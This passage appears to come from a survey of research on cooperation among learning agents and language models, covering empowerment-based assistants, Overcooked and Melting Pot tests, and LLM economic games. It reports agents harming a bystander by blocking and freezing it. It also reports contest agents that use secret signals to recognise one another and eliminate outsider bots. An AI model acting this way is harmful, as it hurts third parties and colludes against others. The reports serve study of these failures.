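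The bystander lost empowerment in all four grids under all four rewards, and every loss was statistically significant. The assistant did not need to harm the bystander in the first grid, because the user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. But the reward was the same either way, so the assistant had no incentive to spare the bystander. For the same reason, it never went back to pull the box out of the way.

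Freezing is the most striking case because it looks hostile. The designers gave the assistant a way to freeze the bystander, but no reward for using it. Presumably the assistant learned to use it because a bystander frozen in the right place stays out of the user's way. A reward based only on one person's options does not depend on whether the agent being hampered is a pursuer or a neighbour. In Tag, hampering the other agents would have protected the assistant's leader, and Franzmeyer and colleagues would have counted that as help.

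A helper again blocked a passage, but for a different reason than in Dead End. The short-sighted helper in Dead End blocked the leader it was meant to help because it undervalued what lay at the end of the passage, and a longer horizon fixed that. The assistant in Disempower-Grid blocked someone whose options it did not count at all, and a longer horizon would not change that. A forecaster who had understood and fixed the first failure would therefore have been wrongly reassured, while one who remembered only that choice-maximising agents sometimes block corridors would have predicted the outcome more or less by luck.

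### How far the bystander result reaches

Yang and colleagues present the harm as a basic problem with this kind of assistance, not a quirk of their experiments. Their main evidence comes from 110 variations on the first grid. The assistant trained on empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box into the blocking position.

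As evidence about layouts, the result of 106 out of 110 is closer to one observation than to 110. The harm depends on the layout, but the variations moved only the key and the goal and kept the walls, the boxes and everyone's starting positions. The assistant did not see the goals, and its reward was designed not to depend on them, so we should expect it to behave in much the same way wherever they are. The test does show that the harm does not depend on the two people wanting the same thing or getting in each other's way.

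Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the grids by hand because the effect occurs only in layouts with a bottleneck, such as a hallway that fits one agent at a time. They also started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast with the bystander as strong as possible, though they say this is not strictly necessary. Their study shows that the harm is possible and gives a reason to expect it where one person's route depends on something an assistant can move. However, it can't be used to estimate how often the harm would occur in a hospital. That would require drawing layouts from real floor plans, or at least at random, and counting how many produce the harm.

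The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected this to be an incomplete fix, but it worked better than they had predicted. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant did harm, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference to it in the rest. This is further evidence that designers can learn something from running a simple grid, even one they built themselves.

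With this remedy, the user earned significantly less reward than with the original assistant across the same layouts, while the bystander earned more. This could happen if, for example, moving a box would raise the user's empowerment by 2 bits and lower the bystander's by 3. An assistant that counts only the user's empowerment would move the box, but one that adds the two would leave it in place, and the user would stay stuck. Limiting the assistant's abilities, as in the grid where it could push boxes but not pull them, worked even less well, because it reduced the help and left the harm about the same. Penalties for side effects, another common proposal, may also work mainly by making an assistant do less. Yang and colleagues add that the joint measure would be hard to use with many bystanders, since the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

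Empowerment was appealing because designers would not need to specify anyone's goals, but when two people are present, designers still have to decide how much each person's options count. Experiments in a small grid can show that this decision is necessary, but they can't determine how much a user should give up for a neighbour.

### A door that agents learned to hold

Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded agents for giving others more options. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026) report that agents learned to hold doors open for each other without such a reward. Their motivating example has two agents and two rooms containing numbered tokens. A room's doors are open only while an agent stands on a button of the matching colour. At the start of each episode, each agent gets a task, such as reaching token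 6 and then token 8, and the team succeeds when both tasks are complete. An agent needs the other to stand on the button both to enter a room and to leave it.

Each task is a finite automaton, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. When an agent reaches token 6, for example, its automaton shrinks to the remaining task, "reach token 8". Every agent sees the whole team's current automata, which show what it and its partner have left to do. The agents trained on many tasks and could take on new ones without retraining.

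Their reward had two parts. All agents got 1 when the last task was complete, and nothing before that. Because so rare a reward is hard to learn from, each agent also received an extra amount that depended on its own task:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Φ is 1 if the agent's own task is complete and 0 if not. If γ is 0.99, for example, the extra reward F is 0.99 at the step when the agent finishes its task and −0.01 at every later step of the episode, because Φ is then 1 both before and after the step. If an agent finished and then left its partner locked in for another hundred steps, these losses would cancel the whole bonus, and the team reward would never come. Yalcinkaya and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that extra rewards of this form do not change which team behaviour is best. They say that rewarding each agent just for its own task, by contrast, prevents cooperation.

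Agents trained on a team's success learned to press the button, hold the door and let the other through, as a designer would have scripted it. The textbook example therefore carried over from scripted to learned behaviour, but this took some engineering. In the researchers' tests, agents needed the extra reward to learn optimal policies, much as the traders in the fruit world needed a hunger penalty before they would trade. In games with four agents, the policies could also fall short if agents had to learn to represent the tasks while learning to carry them out, so the researchers trained the representation beforehand.

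The designers also built the rooms so that nobody could succeed unless someone held a door, and every agent knew its partner's goal. The study tests agents on new tasks much more than on unfamiliar motives.

A team-trained agent holding a door looks the same as the choice-trained helper doing so in the door grid, but their rewards imply different behaviour elsewhere. If the other agent had no task behind the door, the team-trained agent would have no reason to open it. The choice-trained helper would still open it, because an open door gives the other agent more places to go. If the other agent's task lay at the end of a narrow passage, the team-trained agent would have reason to let it in, but a choice-trained helper with a short horizon might block the entrance.

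## Agents tested with partners they did not train with

Most of the agents described so far acted alongside the partners they had trained with. In Wolfpack, for instance, different pairs learned different ways of hunting together, but we can't infer from this how well a wolf from one pair would hunt with a wolf from another.

For a learner, a new partner amounts to a new environment. If T is the game's transition function, a and b are the learner's and the partner's actions, and the partner has a fixed policy π, the learner faces these probabilities:

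T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over every action the partner might take. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) accordingly treats the other players as part of the environment, with their policies as a hidden part of its state. If the partner's policy π changes, the transition function T′ changes too, so an agent can face conditions it did not train in even when every wall, switch and reward stays the same.

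### Private conventions

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. A two-action example shows why this can go wrong. Two robots meet in a corridor, and each keeps to its own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise, they collide and earn nothing.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
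| Robot keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither robot can gain at the other's expense, so this is not a social dilemma. If the partner keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p. The learner shifts towards the left when p is above one half, and its partner does the same. Whichever side happens to be slightly more common early in training becomes the side both robots always keep to. Suppose pair A settles on the left and pair B on the right. Both pairs then earn 1 at every meeting.

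If the two pairs swap members, every meeting ends in a collision. Across many separately trained pairs, about half would settle on each side, so two robots from different pairs would earn 0.5 on average. A robot that tosses a coin also earns 0.5, whoever its partner is, so training doubled the score within each pair but gave no advantage with strangers. Larger tasks can make this worse. If a task involves ten independent choices that must all match, two strangers agree on all ten about once in 1,024 attempts.

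A robot that copies the side its partner took last time would collide only once with a stranger that always takes the same side. But two copiers that start on different sides will swap sides at every meeting and never get past each other unless one of them stops copying and keeps to one side.

Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, but this success need not extend to cooperation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only benefit from a human mistake. In their illustration, it expects 3 points and gets 7. When the players share a reward, the agent relies on its partner to choose well, so it expects 8 points but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Carroll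 and colleagues also mention agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" in the cooperative card game Hanabi to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

### The Overcooked kitchens

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The game had five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily bumped into each other, one with a ring-shaped passage, and one that separated the cooks so that neither could serve a soup alone.

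The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split them into two halves, and trained a model on each half by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict the action a person would take in a given situation. The first model served as a training partner, and the second, called the proxy human, stood in for a stranger at test time. They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a small population that learned together, and agents that finished their training with the first model.

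The self-play and population agents did very well with partners of their own kind, but when paired with the proxy human they struggled to match even a clone that only imitated people. The clone-trained agents did considerably better with the proxy, though not as well as agents that had trained with it. High scores among copies were therefore a poor guide to scores with an unfamiliar partner in the same kitchen.

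Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. The researchers had excluded 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because participants were mainly getting in the agent's way to see how it would react. With these games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Some users would probably also obstruct an agent released to the public.

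The proxy human therefore predicted the direction of the result with people, but the effect was weaker than in simulation. The researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the two effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting to the agents. In the cramped kitchen, self-play agents carrying soup always took the same route to the serving counter, even if someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In the ring, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The clone-trained agents sometimes led and sometimes followed.

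### What unit tests revealed

An average over ordinary games includes few unusual situations. To address this, Knott and colleagues borrowed unit tests from programmers, who use them to check whether a program gives the right output for a particular input. Their tests for cooks are ten hand-crafted examples in three groups.

| What is unusual | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
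| The partner | The agent is blocking the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| The partner, as shown by its past behaviour | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's jobs |

Each situation had several starting positions, because a learned agent may behave differently when an irrelevant object moves by one cell. The researchers designed four new kitchens for the main experiment to avoid fitting their method to the old ones. They compared each agent's pass rate on the tests with its average reward when playing alongside twenty simulated people it had not trained with. Half were clones, and half were hand-built planners that list the jobs to do and choose among them, with human-like pauses and mistakes.

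Averaging can hide large differences between the scores of the two kinds of simulated person. The planner in this comparison had settings fitted to human games.

| Simulated person | Average reward | Unusual states | Unusual partners | Partners known from past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Planner | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

The planner earned only 8% more than the clone, yet passed almost four times as many of the tests with unusual kitchens. With its settings adjusted for skill instead of human likeness, the planner passed 86%, 95% and 75% of the tests in the three groups. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The planner may have had some advantage because the same team wrote both it and the tests, presumably with the same idea of sensible behaviour.

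A developer could also choose a different training method depending on whether they looked at average reward or test scores. When Knott and colleagues started training episodes from situations that had arisen in games between people, the agents passed more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. When agents trained with a mixture of clones and planners instead of clones alone, their average reward rose and their test scores hardly changed. The gain in reward came entirely from one of the four kitchens.

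Whether agents that pass more of the tests work better with people is unknown, because Knott and colleagues didn't compare test results with results from human partners. In their preliminary trials with human partners, people differed so much that only a huge sample would have yielded a clear result. They also give a good reason to write tests, arguing that a user study of ordinary size would miss rare situations that a large user base will eventually produce.

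The tests also leave a gap because the researchers discarded situations in which more than one action was reasonable, such as choosing between fetching an onion and a dish when the partner's hands are empty. Those are the situations where conventions matter. The corridor would have been excluded because left and right are equally correct, so an agent could pass all ten tests and still collide with an unfamiliar partner there.

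### Varied partners or varied kitchens

Researchers have tried to prevent private conventions by varying the partners in training, the kitchens, or both. Weis and colleagues varied the partners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Overcooked, Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with several self-play agents and with less skilled copies of them saved earlier in training. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Centralized Critics in Collaborative Environments* (Mija, 2022), the method beat self-play, population training and behaviour cloning, and people preferred its agents, although it used no human data.

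Knott and colleagues found that training with more varied partners helped only sometimes. Training with twenty clones instead of one improved both reward and test scores, but training with twenty planners usually made no difference or did harm. This surprised them, and they suspect that the planners differed so much from one another that the task became too hard to learn. Mija instead tried a training procedure that evaluates each agent using what both agents see and do. His agents learned about twice as fast but did no better overall with a new partner. This was a small study for a bachelor's degree, but we would expect its result from the corridor example, where helping two robots agree sooner doesn't help them agree with a new partner.

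Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training an agent in many kitchens might make self-play work better by forcing the agent to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained agents with a single partner across a vast number of computer-generated kitchens, and these agents worked with people better than agents trained by the comparison methods did.

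The choice of training kitchens also affects coordination. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares two ways of choosing training layouts. One uses regret, the gap between the reward an agent earned and the best it could have earned, and the other uses the reward itself. For both training methods in this comparison, switching from regret to reward improved coordination with a simulated human in all five test kitchens.

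Training in varied kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners, because it favours habits tied to something both agents can see. Suppose that a bin blocks one side of 80% of corridors. Every robot learns to take the clear side in those corridors, wherever it trained, so robots from different pairs agree there. In the empty 20%, each pair has only its own convention, and two strangers' conventions match half the time. Strangers therefore pass successfully with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9, compared with 0.5 when every corridor is empty. Varied surroundings do not help when they give no reason to prefer one option. An agent then needs to watch its partner and adapt, which it is more likely to learn from varied partners.

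Self-play agents might have failed in the 2019 kitchens because their conventions clashed with their partners', or because a new partner led them into situations they had never seen. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *OvercookedV2* (2025). They included such situations in self-play training, and independently trained agents then cooperated successfully in the original game. They concluded that game was unsuitable as a benchmark for coordination with strangers. In their new version, which gives each cook different information and adds chance events, training on more situations was no longer enough.

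Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, partly because they had also tested a planner that computes a near-optimal joint plan from any situation. The planner also did well with a copy of itself and much worse with the proxy human. But they could run it in only two kitchens, and much of its trouble seemed to come from wrongly expecting its partner to move as efficiently as it did, which is not quite a private convention. The later experiment is a more direct test of the explanation because it changed what the agents had seen and removed most of the failure.

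The original kitchens were a fair test of whether ordinary self-play prepares an agent for a partner it did not train with, and they showed that it does not. But each agent had also trained in only one kitchen, so the experiment could not show whether the cause was a general weakness of self-play or the very narrow training.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Overcooked has two cooks who want the same thing. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe a much broader suite, with more than 50 game worlds and 250 test situations, most of which mix shared and conflicting interests. A test proceeds as follows:

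1. Researchers receive a game world, called a *substrate*, with its map, objects and rules. They can train agents in it for as long as they like and by any method, provided they don't train on the tests.
2. The agents they submit form the *focal population*.
3. The designers of the suite separately prepare a *background population* of bots, which the focal agents never meet in training.
4. A *scenario* places some focal agents and some bots in the substrate. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode the bots are.
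5. The agents play without further training, and their score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

The protocol tests focal agents with new partners, but on a substrate they have already trained on. Memorising the map would not lower an agent's score, so a high score is not evidence that the agent could cooperate on a different substrate.

To make the simplest bots, the designers train agents and select those that already tend to behave as required, such as by planting green berries. For more complicated behaviour, they reward a bot for particular events and then link the resulting skills with short if-then rules. In one substrate, Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only if players leave it to clean a river. One of its bots learned how to clean through training, but follows a handwritten rule to clean only when others are cleaning. Other bots always cooperate, always defect,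 or retaliate permanently after one or two betrayals. Much like Axelrod's entrants, the bots embody particular ideas about how a partner might behave, so a focal population that copes with them has shown only that it can cope with strangers the designers thought of.

Agapiou and colleagues usually make scores comparable by setting a random agent's score to 0 and the score of an agent trained in the test scenario to 1. This scaling can be misleading. In Coins, a version of the Coin Game described earlier, a random agent loses many points. If it scored −50 and the specially trained agent scored 10, an ordinary agent that took coins indiscriminately and ended at 0 would get a scaled score of 50/60, or 0.83. The ordinary agents did score high in Coins, although none of them had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the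 way of competent bots while the others interfered with them.

Training agents on the group's reward instead of their own did not reliably make them better partners. Agents trained this way scored lower overall, but in Clean Up they were the only ones to do significantly better than chance.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. It used four substrates: Clean Up; a larger token game with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs; a game about which colour of berry to plant; and Territory, in which players claim walls and can remove one another from the game. Teams could study the development scenarios and the code of the bots in them, but the organisers kept 51 further scenarios hidden.

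| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best earlier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden ones | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden ones | 23 | 8 |

Eight teams beat the best baseline each time, though not necessarily the same eight, so some teams still succeeded on the hidden scenarios. These scenarios were a milder test than they sound, because teams received scores on twelve of them and could revise their agents before the final. The organisers also concluded that the hidden scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than intended. Both sets used the same kinds of bots in the same four substrates.

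Trivedi and colleagues also tried to predict scores. They labelled each hidden scenario by its substrate and by features such as whether the focal agents were visitors, then fitted models to 90% of the results of eight submissions and predicted the rest. Their best model reduced the squared error by more than two-thirds compared with assuming that each submission would get its average score, so knowing what kind of situation an agent faced improved the predictions. But the model had been fitted to results from the same submissions in the same substrates, so the test covered only new combinations of familiar submissions and scenario features.

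A team with entirely hand-written policies won, outscoring every trained entry in a test with many players and unfamiliar partners. Its agents searched for the shortest route to a goal, kept out of range of other players' weapons and followed different rules in each substrate. The team watched them play and corrected the weaknesses it found. Another leading entry was also rule-based, while others used reinforcement learning with rewards adjusted by hand, sometimes combined with prewritten strategies. The organisers think the rules of these games were simple enough to favour scripts and that trained agents might have done better in more complex games.

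The winning agents used signals to recognise one another and did not win by cooperating with strangers. In Territory, they began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, took any neighbour that failed to perform it to be a bot, and then tried to remove the bots. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only bot and shared its territory. In Clean Up, the winning agents first lined up along a wall, where the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest went to pick apples. The cleaners stopped work once they had seen enough other players in the river. These signals are private conventions like the robots' choice of side in the corridor, except that their developers designed them to tell insiders from strangers.

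The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but they ranked teams only by the focal agents' reward. Suppose two focal agents and one bot would earn 10 each if they shared a territory, but the focal agents would earn 14 each if they removed the bot. Removing the bot would raise the focal agents' score from 10 to 14 and lower everyone's total from 30 to 28. In the contest, teams with high scores often left the bots with low rewards, and the problem was worse among hand-written entries. Agapiou and colleagues had already proposed scoring the effect on the background population as a secondary measure, because it might indicate how agents would affect people. The ranking also averaged over substrates, so the top two teams could win by excelling in a few and doing badly in others. The overall winner was among the weakest in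 the Prisoner's Dilemma game.

Trivedi and colleagues had expected that trained agents would not exploit the difference between insiders and bots, but had not accounted for scripts that would. The trained agents may have failed to exploit the difference partly because they had trouble seeing it. One team that used reinforcement learning thought the best strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma game was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. Its agents could not easily tell the two apart from the images they received, so the team trained them to cooperate with everybody.

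## Language-model agents from economic games to team tasks

Every agent in the Melting Pot contest had either trained in the game it played or followed rules written by a person. A language model normally does neither. It learns mainly by predicting text and then receives further training to follow instructions. Researchers can have it play the Prisoner's Dilemma by describing the game in words, and the same model can also analyse data or draft a report. They can therefore observe one learned agent in both a payoff game and a complex task without retraining it, which was not possible with the wolf agents in Wolfpack.

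### Describing a game to a model

FAIRGAME, a program that Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) extended in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, follows the usual procedure:

1. The researchers specify the payoffs, the available actions, the number of rounds and the models that will play.
2. Before each move, the program fills in a text template with the rules, the payoffs, the round number and everything the players have done so far. The result is the model's prompt.
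3. The model replies in text, and the program extracts an action from the reply.
4. The program works out the payoffs and adds the round to the history for the next prompt.

A language model's parameters stay fixed during the game, unlike a Q-learner's value estimates, and a payoff is only a number in its prompt. The model may use that number to calculate its best reply, repeat what people have written about similar games, or answer as a helpful assistant would, and all of these can lead to the same move. People have written a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit for tat, so a model may have learned part of how it plays from that writing.

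Experimenters often rename the moves to make the game harder to recognise. Huynh and colleagues called them Option A and Option B. Such labels carry a small risk of being swapped by mistake. Their text describes Option A as defection, but in their main payoff table it is the cooperative move. That may be only a misprint, but if the program contained the same error, every reported cooperation rate would actually be a defection rate.

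Their experiment also multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10. This leaves every best reply unchanged, so a player who only maximised expected points would play the same way each time, but the models' cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs. It also varied between English and Vietnamese, at times by as much as it did between models.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, suggests that models retrieve a fixed way of playing for each type of game instead of working out what to do. People usually contribute less to a public good from round to round, but the contributions of the Qwen 2.5 models Teo tested stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in the last round when the prompt announced it. The models Huynh and colleagues tested did move towards defection as the end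 approached, so Teo's account may not apply beyond Qwen 2.5.

### Near-total defection and its exceptions

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own total points. When the models played a game once, with nothing added to it, the newer ones defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

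In some of its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified one action as better whatever the other player did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its cooperation was therefore not necessarily a sign of goodwill. A player that chooses between two actions with equal odds will cooperate about half the time, and a forecaster who mistook that for goodwill would expect the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

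The researchers then added mechanisms that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulated selection process in which models that score well become more common.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
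| Repetition | The same partner again, with recent moves visible | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple reputation | New partners, whose recent moves are visible | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Extended reputation | The same, plus the records of partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | A third party that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Payments between players that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

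Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation among rational, selfish players. Universal defection is also stable, as it is with tit for tat. The models' results ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. Contrary to the theory, models with either form of reputation tended to cooperate more when the game was less likely to continue, although a shorter future gives them less to gain from a good reputation.

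Earlier models behaved less uniformly. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated a human experiment with six models, telling each that it was a student taking part in a research project. Depending on the session, the prompt gave either a fixed number of rounds or a probability that the game would continue after each round. The models behaved differently in a game of exactly one round than in a game with no chance of continuing, although the two games are the same.

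| Player | Cooperation when told there is one round | Cooperation when told the chance of another round is zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7, with extended thinking | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% |

Each model made about 32 decisions per column, so small differences could be due to chance, but Claude 3.5's difference is too large for that. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning a possible future prompts models to cooperate even when the stated chance of that future is zero. When that chance was raised from zero to 75%, the models' average cooperation rate rose only from 33% to 38%, while people's rose from 9% to 38%.

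### Prompts, payoffs and models

Differences in payoffs explain little of the disagreement between these two studies. If we take the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection as one unit, a player who betrays a cooperator gains 1 unit in *CoopEval* and 1.17 in the student experiment. A player who cooperates alone loses 1 unit in *CoopEval* and 0.83 in the student experiment. Despite these similar incentives, cooperation in a single round ranged from 0% to 100%.

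The choice of model matters more. Findings about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are hard to generalise. Tewolde and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which such models cooperated less than others. In the student experiment, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, but Claude 3.7 with extended thinking cooperated in 25% to 66% of its moves, depending on the treatment. In *CoopEval*, models without reasoning defected as consistently as models with it. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train both kinds on text that reasoning models produced. If so, knowing whether a new model is a reasoning model helps less in predicting its behaviour than it did a year earlier.

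To isolate the effect of the prompt, researchers have to change it while keeping the model and the game the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with five commercial models. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p.

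If everyone pays an equal share, each player gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The group does better by paying when

20 > 40(1 − p), or p > ½

When the risk of catastrophe is zero (p = 0), the pool benefits nobody, so neither caution nor concern for others is a reason to contribute. Four of the five models contributed anyway, and four contributed roughly the equal share at every positive risk.

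In the original prompt, the pool was a "climate account" and the group "must" reach the target. Replacing this with neutral wording made no difference. When the researchers added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from paying little at low risk to paying the equal share at high risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid better at each level of risk, but they went on contributing the same amount.

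The instruction to maximise one's own points therefore plausibly explains some of the defection in *CoopEval*, but not all of it, since GPT-4o received the same instruction. The cooperation rate in a game depends on the model, the stated goal and how the prompt describes the future. Anyone using that rate to forecast behaviour in another setting has to specify which of these will stay the same.

The collective-risk experiment also shows why it isn't enough to test a model with copies of itself. Six copies that always contribute 2 reach the target of 120, whether they do so out of habit or because they have weighed the risk. Huynh and colleagues separated the two by adding scripted partners. If the other five players never contribute, the pool cannot reach 120 and every contribution is wasted, but no model consistently kept its money. In mixed groups, a habit that worked among copies could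 fail. Six players who each give their share reach exactly 120, so the group misses its target if one withholds its last 2 units.

### The right average from different individuals

A group of language models can match a human group's average while its members behave quite differently from individual people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people from an earlier experiment. More than 600 players were connected in a network, and in each round every player chose one move to play against all its neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. The prompts called the moves GREEN and BROWN.

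Nine open-weight models showed very different levels of cooperation on the same network. The researchers continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average was closest to people's, so its agreement with the human average is partly a result of selection. Its cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, as people's did.

Individual behaviour is a fairer test because the researchers did not use it to choose the model. The table gives the average percentage of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets. Each player has 4 neighbours in the lattice and 2 to 16 in the mixed network.

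| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Mixed, fixed neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Mixed, new neighbours each round | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

In three of the four networks, people differed from one another much more than copies of the model did. As a baseline, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated players who ignored their neighbours and cooperated at random at the average human rate. These random players matched the human distribution better than the language model did in at least two of the four networks.

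The model also responded to its neighbours differently from humans. On the fixed lattice, after a player cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from the human figure by about 39 percentage points on average. After a player defected, the relation with its neighbours' behaviour reversed, and the model cooperated less when more of its neighbours cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human ones but did not correct these responses.

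A forecast based only on average cooperation rates can miss differences in how populations respond to a changed situation. Suppose two populations both cooperate 30% of the time on average. In the first, every member cooperates 30% of the time. In the second, 30% of members always cooperate and the rest never do. If members can choose their partners, cooperators in the second population can find each other, while the first has no reliable cooperators to find.

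### From six games to a scientific report

Researchers have also put language models into richer simulations such as GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), where agents share a resource and have to keep it from running out. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, societies of agents overuse the resource. Testing whether behavior in a simple game predicts behavior in a more complex task requires scores for the same models in both, so a richer simulation alone is not enough.

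Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) collected data on both economic games and team tasks in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They tested 41 open-weight models from twelve families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play six games, usually with two groups of five players, and ran each game 50 times.

In the Weakest-Link game, players choose an effort e from 0 to 10 and earn

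2 × (lowest effort among all ten players) − e

If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10. If one player drops to 3, the others earn −4. In the Common-Pool Resource game, players take up to 10 tokens each from a pool of 100, and the remainder triples before everyone shares it equally. Each token a player takes earns it 1 and reduces its share of the pool by 0.3, so a player always earns more by taking. But everyone earns 30 if nobody takes anything and 10 if everyone takes the maximum. A variant lets players pay to punish members of their own group. The other games were a collective-risk game like the one above, a public goods game, and O-Ring.

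O-Ring needs more explanation because it became the most consistent predictor. Each player withdraws w units, from 0 to 10, from a shared pool of 200. The withdrawal is also the player's investment, since it sets the quality of that player's work at w/10. A team's production is

1000 × (share of the pool left) × (product of its five members' qualities)

If both teams produce at least 50, every player earns 20 − w. Otherwise, every player loses w. The results are easy to calculate when all ten players withdraw the same amount.

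| Each player withdraws | Production per team | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 8 | 197 | 12 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

The best common choice is 6. Withdrawing less ruins the project, and withdrawing more is wasteful but still succeeds.

In the complex task, four teams of two or three agents analysed a synthetic dataset and wrote a scientific report. One team described the data, the second built a model, the third evaluated it, and the fourth wrote the report from the others' results. The datasets concerned ecology, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers and mineral-style resource mapping, and the researchers knew the right answers. The teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10. Kumar and colleagues sampled 3,473 of the 9,840 possible combinations of model and condition and carried out 17,388 runs.

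Another language model graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy (whether it described the true patterns), quality (whether its methods were rigorous) and completeness (whether all seven sections had real content). The coefficients below are the changes in each score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a game measure, with the other games, three benchmark scores, model size and the task conditions held constant.

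| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
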